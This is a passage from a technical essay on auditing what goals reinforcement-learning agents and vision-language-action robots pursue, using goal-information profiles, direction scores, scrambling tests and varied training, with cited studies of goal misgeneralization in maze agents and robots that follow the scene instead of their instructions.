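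If the agent stands at a fork with the gem on one branch and the line on the other, the auditor can swap the two objects. An agent that goes toward the gem 89% of the time in both arrangements has 1 − h(0.11), or 0.50 bits, of information about the arrangement, and so does an agent that goes toward the line 89% of the time. To tell which object the agent is pursuing, the auditor has to move them separately and make a profile for each. A gem-seeker's steps would change when the gem moved and stay the same when only the line moved. This would identify the proxy goal as well as the failure.

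In a follow-up study, *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that shrinking the picture to 64 × 64 pixels for the network made the lines invisible about half of the time, but the gems only about 20% of the time. The original agent may therefore sometimes have chosen the gem because it was the only object it could see. A profile for the line would have been low in those pictures, and an auditor might have mistaken the fault in the picture for a preference.

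The researchers built a simpler version without this problem, using 5 × 5 mazes with no dead ends and objects redrawn in pure colors. The first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so poor visibility was not the whole explanation. They then trained 100 agents, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's starting parameters and the training mazes. Most strongly preferred the gem, but several had no preference and got through mazes just as well.

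When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red test line with a green one, many agents preferred the line to the gem. This would be strange if the agents were simply choosing between color and shape, since neither red nor green is yellow. They suggest it happens because the network receives each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow consists of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line using only the green channel. It then responds to a green line or a yellow gem but barely detects a red line.

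Further tests on a black background supported this. Roughly equal numbers of agents preferred a red line to a green one and a green line to a red one, and many had no strong preference. That preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they favored the yellow gem over the red line. The researchers had expected a closer relationship, and a few agents didn't fit the pattern at all.

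A profile can therefore show an auditor that an object matters without showing which of its properties matters. Moving the gem would show that it attracts the agent. Unless the auditor repeated the test with red and green objects, they would naturally conclude that the agent seeks yellow objects, when it actually responds to one color channel. The results would also apply only to the network tested. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, which an audit of any of the other 511 would not have predicted.

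### What the profile adds to counting cheese

A much simpler audit is to move the cheese and count how often the mouse reaches it. Langosco and colleagues discovered the problem this way in the maze agent trained with cheese always in the corner, without measuring any information. The profile would not have revealed the problem earlier, because it also requires mazes with the cheese in new places. It might, however, detect a weak effect in fewer runs and show where in the maze the problem lies.

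As with the coin in CoinRun, success rates include a good deal of luck. In many mazes the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so an agent that only seeks the corner collects it anyway. This is why Mini and colleagues kept only mazes with a decision square. Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured the same effect by making one of their two objects invisible. Agents still stepped on it about 20% of the time on their way to the other one, so the researchers treated an 80% success rate as a full preference. Goal information is exactly zero for an agent that passes over the cheese by accident, because it would have taken the same steps with the cheese somewhere else.

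Long paths also make success rates hard to interpret. If a mouse takes each correct step with probability 0.95, it completes a five-step path without a mistake 77% of the time and a 20-step path only 36% of the time, though its interest in the cheese could be the same in both cases. So Peli and Alex looked at the probability of the first step toward the cheese in their edited mazes instead of counting how often the mouse reached it.

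Reading the network's probabilities directly also takes fewer runs than watching its choices. The hypothetical agent in the first calculation chooses the cheese's branch 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a mouse that ignores the cheese. An auditor who only watched which branch it took would need about 180 runs before the difference was twice the standard error. An auditor who read the probabilities could see the difference after two runs, one for each position of the cheese.

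Most of these benefits, though, come from moving the cheese and reading the action probabilities, not from converting the result to bits. At a fork where the auditor knows the right step, the probability of taking it is easier to understand than a value in bits, and it shows whether the mouse moves toward the cheese or away from it. Bits become useful when there are many goals and several possible steps, because they put all the squares of a maze on one scale and let the auditor compare each value with that of a perfect cheese-seeker. The auditor can also calculate them without specifying the correct step, which matters more in environments where that step is hard to work out than in a maze without loops.

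It is still unclear whether a profile would work in practice, but the 15 networks that Langosco and colleagues trained would allow a direct test. They found that agents generally did better in fully random mazes as the cheese region grew. If the profile works, goal information far from the corner should be close to zero for n = 1 and n = 2 and mostly rise with n. A network trained with cheese anywhere in the maze would serve as a control. If its goal information were also low at some squares, the likely cause there would be a lack of skill rather than a wrong goal.

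Even the network with the largest n, which was trained with cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region, would probably have an imperfect profile that fades with distance from the top-right corner. When Mini and colleagues repeated their regression on the 13 networks from n = 3 to n = 15, with about 550 mazes each, every network was less likely to reach the cheese the farther it lay from that corner.

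## Does an agent that responds to a goal pursue it?

A high value in a goal-information profile does not establish that an agent pursues its goal, because an agent that works against every goal it receives can have the highest possible value. An agent that reaches every goal by the same route can have a value of zero, so a low value does not establish that the agent pursues something else. Low values still expose some agents that neglect a stated goal, and the clearest measured cases are robots that ignore their instructions.

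### An agent that takes the opposite arm

An agent that always takes the arm opposite its goal in the T-shaped corridor never reaches that goal. It still has 1 bit of goal information at the junction, the same as an obedient agent.

The same ambiguity affects lower values. If an agent takes the correct arm with probability q, its goal information is 1 − h(q), where h is again the entropy of a coin. Since h(0.9) equals h(0.1), an agent that takes the correct arm nine times in ten has 0.53 bits of goal information, and so does one that takes the wrong arm nine times in ten. At a junction with three branches and a goal at the end of each, an agent that always takes the next branch clockwise from the correct one would have log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, the same as an agent that always chooses correctly.

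Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove a general version of this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. Their paper is about how much power people keep when they work with AI systems, so the goal belongs to a person. They measure I(G;ξ|s), the information between the goal and the whole path ξ from state s, not just the next action.

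Suppose we shuffle the goals, so that an agent with one goal now takes the paths it used to take with another. If the goals are equally likely, the goal information stays the same, because the paths are the same and are only matched to different goals. This also holds for a single action, since shuffling equally likely goals only reorders the terms in the formula for goal information. But if the agent used to reach only the goal it had, and the shuffle moves every goal, the agent now fails at all of them.

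Their numerical example has two goals. The person reaches the intended goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. The path therefore identifies the goal in 90% of cases and gives no information about it in the rest, for an average of 0.9 bits. Swapping the two goals leaves the information at 0.9 bits but reduces the success rate to 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the same holds for any statistic that shuffling leaves unchanged. If an auditor replaced mutual information with another such measure of how much the policies for different goals differ, the result still would not guarantee that the agent reaches any of those goals.

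The research on subgoals by van Dijk, Goyal and their colleagues avoided this problem because their agents earned reward for reaching the right goal. An agent that used goal information to go to the wrong place would have lost reward. An auditor examining an unfamiliar agent can't assume that it uses goal information to reach the right goal.

### What success implies about information

Success does guarantee some information. Suppose an observer watches the agent's path and guesses that its goal was whichever one it reached. If the agent fails to reach its goal in a share e of runs, the observer is wrong at most that often. Fano's inequality, which gave the lowest possible reading for a mostly obedient agent at the junction, also gives one for the whole path. In its simplest form, the lower bound that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive is

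I(G;ξ|s) ≥ log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1),

for N equally likely goals, no two of which the same path can satisfy, and an error rate no worse than random guessing. With two goals and a 90% success rate, the bound is 0.53 bits, as at the junction. The actual value in their example, 0.9 bits, is higher because the failures look different from either success.

The bound lets an auditor rule out high success rates but not low ones. With two goals, a reading of 0.9 bits means the agent's success rate could be anywhere from zero to about 98.7%. A low reading is therefore evidence that the agent often fails to reach its goals, but a high reading does not show that it succeeds.

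In less contrived settings, prospects of success and information tend to rise together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five goals. The simulated person always took the best action for the goal, and nothing was shuffled. The state with the best prospects of success was on average at about the 96th percentile for information, but it had the most information in only 41.8% of environments.

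### An agent that follows the walls

A low reading is not a concern where the same step serves every goal, as in the stem of the T. It can also be harmless where an auditor would expect the agent to make a choice.

Goyal and colleagues trained InfoBot in mazes of two connected rooms and tested it in longer chains of rooms. The agent saw only a 3 × 3 patch of squares and had to reach a green square in the farthest room. It quickly settled on following the walls, which suited its narrow view. In mazes with ten small rooms it succeeded almost every time, while an ordinary agent with the same goal input solved fewer than half. In a different task, where the agent could see a whole room at once, InfoBot kept to the middle of the rooms and went straight from doorway to doorway, which suited its wider view.

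A strict wall-follower reaches its goal in these mazes, but until the goal comes into view, it takes the same step wherever the goal is. Its profile is therefore flat, and an auditor might mistakenly conclude that it had learned the wrong goal.

Wall-following also shows that the test at the junction of the T depends on an assumption. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall enters the left arm first. If its goal is not there, it follows the wall back out and continues to the right end. With arms five squares long, reaching a goal on the right takes ten extra steps. The agent has 0 bits at the junction when it arrives from the stem, yet it reaches its goal every time. The goals require different actions at the junction only if a wrong turn ends the run, or if the delay matters. An auditor therefore has to decide how much delay is acceptable before treating a reading of zero as a fault.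 (The habit is still fragile. In a maze with detached blocks of wall, a wall-follower could circle one of them forever.)

Different goals can also share the best action by coincidence. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this aliasing and note that if 100 goals lead to only two kinds of behavior, the behavior carries at most 1 bit of information about the goal. In 33.1% of the states in their random environments, at least two of the five goals had the same best action.

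Noise in the environment reduced the information in the simulations much more than aliasing did. Uncertainty about which of the five goals the agent had started at 2.32 bits. Seeing the outcome left 1.69 bits unresolved because different actions could lead to the same place, and 0.14 bits because of aliasing. An auditor who reads the action probabilities directly avoids the larger loss, which is a good reason to measure actions rather than outcomes.

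### The choice of goals changes the reading

Every reading also depends on which goals the auditor tries and how often. Suppose an agent at the junction of the T can be told to go left, go right, or stop. It obeys the first two instructions perfectly but turns right when told to stop.

| Goals the auditor tries | Goal information | Value for an obedient agent |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right, 50% each | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
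| Right and stop, 50% each | 0.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| All three equally often | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Left 49%, right 49%, stop 2% | 1.00 bits | 1.12 bits |

The agent is the same in every row. An auditor who never tries "stop" finds nothing wrong, and one who tries it as rarely as it might occur in ordinary use finds a shortfall of only 0.12 bits. That shortfall could easily be mistaken for a few wrong turns, even though the agent never stops when told to. Trying all the goals equally often makes the fault easier to see, but the auditor still has to think of including "stop".

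### Training on distant goals

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies policies in which low sensitivity to the goal is a real fault. These policies learn from recordings without goals attached. For each recorded action, the training procedure picks a state from later in the same recording and treats it as the goal. The policy learns to take that action when given that goal. This is called hindsight relabeling, and the number of steps between the action and the chosen state is the relabeling horizon.

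Write A_t for the action at time t and S_{t+k} for the state k steps later. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any k′ greater than k,

I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) ≤ I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t),

provided that the recorded behavior and the environment depend only on the current state. The action can affect the later state only through the earlier one, so the later state cannot contain more information about the action.

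The information strictly falls when different paths merge. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put three cubes in place, in any of six orders. Suppose the recordings contain all six equally often. Once the first cube is in place, an observer can tell which cube the robot chose first, which is 1.58 bits of information. The final arrangement is the same for all six orders, so it gives no information about the first choice. Mistakes that an agent later corrects have a similar effect.

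If most training goals are distant, the policy gains little from using its goal input and might learn to neglect it even when the goal is near. Comparing success rates alone could not show this, because distant goals are also harder to reach. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a perfect planner at test time to break each task into subgoals a fixed number of steps apart and give them to the policy one by one. Every policy then faced the same tasks and the same short distances, and only the training horizon differed.

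The researchers ran this test in four simulated environments where a robot arm handles cubes and other objects. Policies trained by behavioral cloning, which imitates recorded actions, became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as the training horizon grew. Reinforcement learning policies declined less, by an amount that depended on the training method. When they replaced a quarter, a half or three quarters of the training goals with unrelated states, every method did worse. Policies trained on some distant goals but mostly near ones could still do well, so distance alone doesn't explain the decline.

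A second result suggests why imitation is more vulnerable. Let π* be the policy that training aims for and β the recorded behavior averaged over goals. Zhou and colleagues show that

E[D_TV(π*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ_Q²]/(8α²) + I(A;G|S).

D_TV measures the distance between two sets of action probabilities, Δ_Q is the difference in estimated value between the best and worst actions, and α sets how closely the policy follows the recordings. Either term can make reinforcement learning depart from the average behavior. Imitation has only the second term, so when the goals carry little information about the actions, it stays close to what it would do without a goal.

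These results measure information in the training data. To examine the trained policies, the researchers measured input gradients, which show how much the action changes when the goal or the state changes very slightly. As the training horizon grew, sensitivity shifted from the goal to the state in every type of policy and at all distances, including for nearby goals. In the policies trained by imitation, sensitivity to the goal collapsed.

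Zhou and colleagues warn that an input gradient does not estimate I(A;G|S). Suppose an obedient agent in the T receives the horizontal position of its target as a number. Moving the target slightly within the left arm does not change the agent's turn, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, even though the goal information is 1 bit. The measurements by Zhou and colleagues therefore support the idea behind a profile but do not test a profile itself.

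They also consider low sensitivity to distant goals unsurprising since, for example, where a cube has to end up shouldn't affect how a robot arm reaches for it. They are concerned about the loss of sensitivity to nearby goals. An auditor can use the same distinction, because goals close enough to change the correct next step give a much clearer test of neglect than distant ones.

Their repair starts from an existing method in which a teacher policy, trained only on nearby goals, guides a student policy that has to reach distant ones. They also required the student's action to depend on the state in the same way as the teacher's, by matching the two policies' gradients. They named the new method Sobolev bootstrapping and tested it in 16 simulated environments. Average success was higher than with the original method in 13, the same in one and slightly lower in two.

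| Environment | Original method | With matched gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 40% | 57% |
| Three cubes | 4% | 30% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 3% |
| 4 × 4 button puzzle | 26% | 41% |
| 3 × 3 button puzzle | 9% | 15% |
| Largest maze for a four-legged robot | 73% | 87% |

The repair is not a general solution, since a different method solved the 3 × 3 puzzle 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues also say that some of the improvement in the mazes may come from a change in network design.

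Although the researchers matched only the gradients for the state, sensitivity to the goal rose too. This fits the explanation that neglecting the goal had limited the policies' performance. But the repair also changed which parts of the scene influenced the policy. When the robot had to move just one cube in a three-cube scene, success rose from 18% to 74%, and sensitivity was concentrated on the cube the robot was handling. Better use of the goal and fewer distractions could both have contributed, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

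### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

The most direct evidence of a neglected goal comes from robots controlled by vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The instruction is an explicit goal, so researchers can change it without changing the scene.

Ordinary success rates can hide the fact that a model neglects its instructions. *LangForce* (2026) reports that one such model succeeded at 47.8% of attempts on 24 simulated tasks when given instructions, while a version that saw only the images succeeded at 44.6%. The test scenes were so similar to the training scenes that the model could usually tell from the image what to do.

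Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) separated the instruction from the scene in *Encoded but Not in Control*. In simulation, they used ten scenes with six objects each. Training had paired each scene with an instruction about one object, such as to pick up the ketchup and put it in the basket. The researchers kept the scene but changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested four models in simulation and two of them on physical robots.

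| Model and setting | Went for the object named | Went for the original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, physical robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, physical robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much information the instruction gives about which object the robot goes for. The estimate assumes that each of the six objects is named equally often, that the robot always goes for the original object when that is the one named, and that the few trials in which it goes for neither the named object nor the original count as one further outcome. In simulation, the result is about 0.28 bits for π0.5 and 0.03 bits for GR00T N1.7, compared with log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, for a robot that always obeys. A profile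 of these robots would have given a clear warning. The cause resembles that of the maze agent's failure, since the scene always indicated the right object in training and nothing penalized a robot for ignoring the words.

The robots do respond to language, however. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random, unrelated sentence, success at the original task in these scenes fell from 98.2% to 64.9% for π0.5 and from 98.5% to 52.8% for GR00T N1.7. An auditor who included such sentences among the goals would find that the robot's actions depend quite strongly on its instructions. Naming another object in the scene also changed the models' intermediate predictions of their movements, but Jiang and colleagues caution that the size of such a change doesn't show that the robot is moving toward the named object.

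The network also retained the object's name. Jiang and colleagues probed two models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and could identify the object almost perfectly from activations at the words of the instruction. This is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because those words include the object's name.

A robot might also fail because it lacks the skill to handle a less familiar object. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) presents evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Its benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 tasks that give new instructions in familiar scenes, and it records whether the robot's gripper touches the named object, even if the robot doesn't complete the task. On average, π0.5 touched the named object in 30.8% of trials and the object from the original task in 65.6%. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 4.7% and 83.6%.

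In one group of these tasks, the researchers removed the original object and kept the new instructions. The robots then touched the right object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, averaged over three models. They could therefore find and reach many of these objects, but had gone to the original object instead when it was present. Even without it, they missed the right object in more than a third of trials, so lack of skill probably accounts for some of the failures.

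### A companion test of direction

A profile needs a second measurement that shows whether the agent's action moves it toward the goal that changed it. For each goal g, let T_g be the set of actions that bring the agent closer to g along the shortest available path. The auditor can then compare how often the agent takes one of those actions when g is its goal with how often it does so by default:

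D(s) = Σ_g p(g) [π(T_g|s,g) − π₀(T_g|s)].

This direction score is positive if the agent tends to move toward its goals, negative if it tends to move away from them, and zero if its goals make no difference on average. It uses the same action probabilities as the profile, so it requires no more runs. At the junction of the T, the score can distinguish agents that goal information can't tell apart.

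| Agent at the junction | Goal information | Direction score |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 1 bit | +0.5 |
| Obeys 90% of the time | 0.53 bits | +0.4 |
| Obeys 10% of the time | 0.53 bits | −0.4 |
| Always takes the opposite arm | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| Picks an arm at random, but runs for one goal and walks for the other | 1 bit | 0 |
| Always turns left | 0 bits | 0 |

The auditor should keep both numbers. The goal of the agent that runs or walks clearly affects what it does, but not where it goes. The direction score alone would not distinguish this agent from one that ignores its goal completely. The robots that did worse after a random sentence may be a milder case of the same behavior.

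Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a counterpart for whole runs, which also works when one run can satisfy several goals. Let P be the share of runs that satisfy the goal the agent was pursuing, and K the average number of goals that a run satisfies, intended or not. With N equally likely goals, a run would satisfy the right one by chance with probability c = K/N. They prove that

I(G;ξ|s) ≥ P log₂(P/c) + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P)/(1 − c)].

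With four goals and one satisfied in each run, an agent that always reaches its goal must have 2 bits of information about that goal, while an agent that reaches it a quarter of the time need not have any. An agent that never reaches its goal must have at least 0.42 bits, because avoiding a goal also takes information about it. The sign of P − c shows whether the agent does better or worse than chance.

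The wall-follower, whose direction score at the junction is 0, also passes this version of the test. It reaches its goal in every run, so P is 1. It passes through the left end on the way to the right end, so it reaches an average of 1.5 of the two goals per run, and c is 0.75. P − c is therefore 0.25, which is positive, as it should be for an agent that reaches its assigned goal.

Fang and colleagues' method for helping robots that tend to ignore instructions also depends on which way the instruction pushes the robot. The method compares the robot's planned movements with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. If the instruction pushes the robot slightly toward the right object, the exaggerated movement should get it there more often. For π0.5, the rate of touching the right object rose from 30.8% to 46.3% when a separately trained model supplied the movement without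 the instruction. This suggests that the instruction had been pushing the robot the right way, but too weakly. For an agent that takes the opposite arm, the same method would strengthen the push toward the wrong arm.

In a maze, the auditor can find the actions that lead toward each goal by counting steps. This is harder for a robot arm, so Fang and colleagues' simpler criterion, whether the gripper touches the right object, may be the practical choice. This criterion also helps separate a wrong goal from a lack of skill. π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of trials but completed the task in fewer than half of those.

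## What can be measured when the objective was never an input?

An auditor can test a robot that takes instructions by giving it a new one and seeing whether it obeys, but the maze agent takes no instructions. Its policy, π(a|s), depends only on the state, so there is no goal variable G to vary and I(A;G|S=s) is undefined.

Adding a goal input after training does not help. Suppose an auditor gives the finished network an extra input that can be set to "cheese" or "corner" but connects to none of its layers. Then π(a|s,g) equals π(a|s) under both labels, and so does the default policy, so every ratio in the formula is 1 and the profile is 0 bits everywhere. The result would be the same for a network that always finds the cheese, one that always goes to the corner, and an untrained one.

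Moving the cheese only partly solves this problem. It shows whether the agent responds to the cheese's location, but training has already determined whether the agent pursues cheese at all, and nothing in the image can change that. Some implicit objectives, such as the tree-chopping agent's objective of chopping sparingly, have no object to move. To learn about such objectives, an auditor has to vary either the features of the environment or the training itself.

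### Scrambling what the agent can see

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) defines semantic information as the information about its surroundings that a system needs to keep existing. The definition is meant to separate information that matters to the system from mere correlation. To find this information, Kolchinsky and Wolpert break the correlation between the system and its surroundings and see how much worse the system does.

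A rock moved to a different field lasts as long as before, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm ocean is about as likely to survive the next hour. But a bird that has hidden its food is more likely to starve if it is moved to a random part of the forest. Its memory of the hiding places therefore has a high value, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert calculate as the bird's viability when its memory is correlated with where the food is, minus its viability without that correlation. The value can be negative, as for a mutant bacterium they describe that senses food and swims away from it, and would do better if it sensed nothing. Goal information has no sign, so it would not show that this correlation is harmful.

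Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the idea to a simulated forager. It moves at constant speed, burns fuel, turns toward any food it detects within a radius R, and collects food within a smaller radius r. The researchers added a random error to the direction it turned. The parameter η sets the size of this error, from 0 for a perfect sensor to 1 for a useless one, so the sensor supplies log₂(1/η) bits each time the forager detects food. They simulated 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 noise levels.

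Noise barely shortened the forager's life up to a critical level,

η_c = (1/π) arcsin(r/R),

and shortened it sharply beyond that. The reason is geometric. If r is half of R, a forager that is wrong by up to 30 degrees still passes close enough to collect the food. That corresponds to η = 1/6, or about 2.6 bits. A more accurate sensor supplies more bits, but they hardly prolong the forager's life. The same threshold appeared with all four search patterns that the researchers tried.

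An auditor could use this method on a trained policy by replacing survival with success at a candidate goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would probably see this as a step backward, because they object to measures that assign a goal from outside, which make the information meaningful to the scientist and not to the system. But a maze network's survival doesn't depend on reaching the cheese, so the auditor has to supply the standard of success.

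They also reject definitions based on a system's history. In their example, a frog snaps at small black spots because such spots were usually flies in its evolutionary past, so on a historical account the spot means "fly". By the same reasoning, the top-right corner would mean "cheese" to the maze agent, because that is where the cheese was in training. This explains why the agent goes to the corner, but an auditor who relied on it would wrongly predict that the agent finds the cheese.

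Scrambling has trouble distinguishing an agent's goal from other things that affect its success. Suppose a robot drives down a two-lane corridor to a charging dock, which is always at the far end. A coin toss decides which lane a box blocks, and the robot always takes the free lane. An auditor edits the robot's camera picture so that the box appears in a lane chosen by a second coin toss. The picture is wrong half the time, so the robot's success at reaching the dock falls from 100% to 50%. Its choice of lane carries 1 bit of information about where the box appears. The dock never moves, so scrambling its position changes nothing. If the auditor took these results at face value, they would identify the box as the goal and overlook the dock.

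The sign of the effect partly corrects this. With a correct picture the robot never hits the box, and with a scrambled one it hits the box half the time. Information about the box therefore has a value of +0.5 for the goal "reach the dock" and −0.5 for "reach the box", which shows that the box is an obstacle. The sign does not distinguish cues from goals, though. If a lamp always hangs over the free lane and the robot steers by the lamp, scrambling the lamp's position makes the robot less likely to reach the dock and less likely to pass the lamp, so the lamp looks like a goal.

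An agent can also pursue something it does not need. Sowinski and colleagues calculate how long a forager with a useless sensor survives on food it runs into by chance. At half a critical speed, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last, and at 90% of that speed, ten times as long. Near the critical speed, it survives almost indefinitely. Near that speed, a forager with a perfect sensor would still turn toward every piece of food it detected, but scrambling its sensor would hardly affect its survival. An auditor should therefore record changes in the agent's actions as well as in its success.

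### The training reward as the variable

The implicit objective did vary at one point, when the developers chose the reward. Let R now stand for the training reward, and suppose the developers train many networks, choosing reward r with probability p(r). Write π̄_r(a|s) for the average policy of the networks trained with r. The information that an action carries about the reward is then

I(A;R|S=s) = Σ_r p(r) D_KL[π̄_r(a|s) ‖ Σ_r′ p(r′) π̄_r′(a|s)].

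This is the formula for goal information with the reward in place of the goal. Suppose half of the networks are rewarded for reaching the cheese and half for reaching the corner, and all of them train in mazes with randomly placed cheese. If each network learns the goal it was rewarded for, the two groups move in different directions at every decision square, and the value there is 1 bit.

If the cheese is always in the corner during training, the two groups have the same kind of training record. They therefore end up with the same mixture of policies, and I(A;R|S=s) is 0 at every state, including mazes that no network has seen. A value of 0 shows that the two objectives were indistinguishable in training, but not which of them the networks learned.

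The measure also describes the training process, not any single network. Suppose nine in ten networks learn the goal that earned them reward and the tenth learns the other. The value at a decision square is then 0.53 bits, whether the audited network is one of the nine or the tenth. It would also be 0.53 bits if every network pursued its rewarded goal 90% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, and the one that strongly preferred a white gem would hardly have affected such an average.

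*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical reason for this gap. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. In its example, a mouse stands on slippery ice between two squares and moves the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time, so choosing right gets the cheese 70% of the time and choosing left gets it 30%. If the cheese were on the left that often instead, the figures would be reversed, and a mouse that could learn about the change would start choosing left.

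A policy can adapt to the change only if the change comes before the policy is fixed. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermostat. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still switch the cooler on in a cold room, but designers who knew about the replacement would have built the thermostat differently. The thermostat together with its design process therefore counts as an agent, but the thermostat alone does not. Similarly, a reinforcement learning process is an agent on this definition, but the frozen policy it produces generally is not.

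This definition has an advantage over the comparison of agents and devices by Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on what a system does. Kenton and colleagues point out that a rock exactly the right size to block a pipe might pass as an agent on that approach. The rock fails Kenton and colleagues' test because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. But their test is not much use for predicting where a particular mouse will go. The mouse in the maze walks past the cheese even though the process that produced it did respond to its reward.

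Retraining is expensive, too, and an auditor who has only the finished network may not know enough about its training to repeat it.

### What varied training has shown

Researchers have compared many training runs, but they usually varied the environment and kept the reward the same. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and larger shares reduced it further. Enlarging the cheese region in the maze had a more gradual effect, probably because a slightly larger region still keeps the cheese near the corner, whereas a randomly placed coin is often far from the end of the level.

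Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few training levels where the proxy goal and the true goal conflict may not be enough to prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose the total reward in any level is between 0 and 1, and the two goals conflict in 5% of training levels. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is at most 0.05 below the best possible. Training may stop at this policy if it gets no closer to the best possible average than that. The policy could then lose nearly all the available reward in a deployment where the goals conflict in most levels.

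Experiments in three grid environments varied the share of training levels that separated the two goals, from 0.001% to 10%. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top-left corner. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels separated the cheese from the corner. The threshold was about the same in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough. An auditor who knows this share therefore has useful evidence, but cannot apply the same threshold to every task.

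The researchers also tried training methods based on regret, which is the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the policy earns there. These methods train more often on levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it trains more on those levels. In the corner task, all of the regret-based methods led to the intended goal when only 1% of levels distinguished the two goals. The most advanced method succeeded in all three tasks even at 0.001%, but it used the exact best reward for each level, which researchers can calculate only in simple environments. With a more realistic estimate, the same method did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests.

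One of their tests comes close to an audit. They recorded each agent's reward in 122 versions of a single maze, with the same walls and starting square but different cheese positions. Agents trained with a larger share of separating levels or a more advanced method coped with more of these positions. Varied training thus seems to extend the area in which the agent responds to the cheese, which is consistent with the 5 × 5 network's stronger response to nearby cheese. However, the test used only one agent per condition and recorded rewards rather than action probabilities.

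Brown and Young came closest to using the reward itself as the variable, because they changed which object earned it. They also aimed to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. To do this, they expanded their set of agents from 108 to 298, some of which had trained with a distracting object in the maze. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair.

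Their method, latent policy gradients, simulates training with ten numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Every object x has a value v(x), and training on a target g raises that target's value to a fixed level, 1/τ. Other objects gain or lose value according to how similar they are to the target. If k(x,g) is the similarity and training runs until the values settle, the new value is

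v_new(x) = v(x) + [k(x,g)/k(g,g)] · (1/τ − v(g)).

When an agent chooses between two objects, the probability of reaching each one is proportional to e raised to that object's value, and reaching neither has a value of 0. The similarities come from fitting the model to the agents' choices.

For example, suppose the target is a red cross. The table follows two other objects through the formula with the published settings.

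| Object | Value before training | Similarity to the target, k(x,g)/k(g,g) | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross (the target) | −1.38 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | −1.19 | 0.626 | 0.57 |
| Red diamond | −1.76 | 0.291 | −0.94 |

In a maze with a blue cross and a red diamond, the model predicts that the agent reaches the cross first in 56% of runs, the diamond in 12%, and neither in 32%. It predicts that shape matters more than color, although the reward never distinguished between them.

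Brown and Young measured prediction error as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted outcomes. On held-out training histories, the error was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for a prediction that gives all three outcomes equal probability. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted those with two stages fairly well, with an error of 0.185 against 0.378. The full model identified the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of clear cases, or 79.0% excluding runs that reached neither object. Both percentages are probably slightly too high, since they come from data used to fit the model.

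A version that used only the last stage of training had a higher error on held-back histories, 0.207, so earlier rewards also affected the trained agents. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that ignored it had an error of 0.155. The results all come from one type of network in one kind of maze. Each agent also had only one random seed, so it is unknown how much two agents with the same history would differ. Before running an agent, auditors can use such a model to help choose which rival goals to test. They still need to run the test, because the model gives the same prediction for every network with the same history.

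### A habit that looks like a goal

A policy might also reach its goal in training through habits, without representing the goal. Langosco and colleagues note that agents trained in too narrow a range of environments tend to memorize simple sequences of actions. Suppose a mouse trains in an empty 5 × 5 room with the cheese always at the top right, and learns to go right if the next square is open and up otherwise. This rule takes it to the cheese by a shortest route from every square, so the mouse earns every reward.

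The table compares this mouse with one that works out a shortest route to the corner and chooses at random when several are equally short.

| Test | Mouse with the rule | Mouse that seeks the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cheese and measure goal information | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Score "reach the corner" by maximum entropy goal-directedness, starting at the bottom left | 9.9 bits | 9.9 bits |
| Scramble the view of the walls | Steps change | Steps change |
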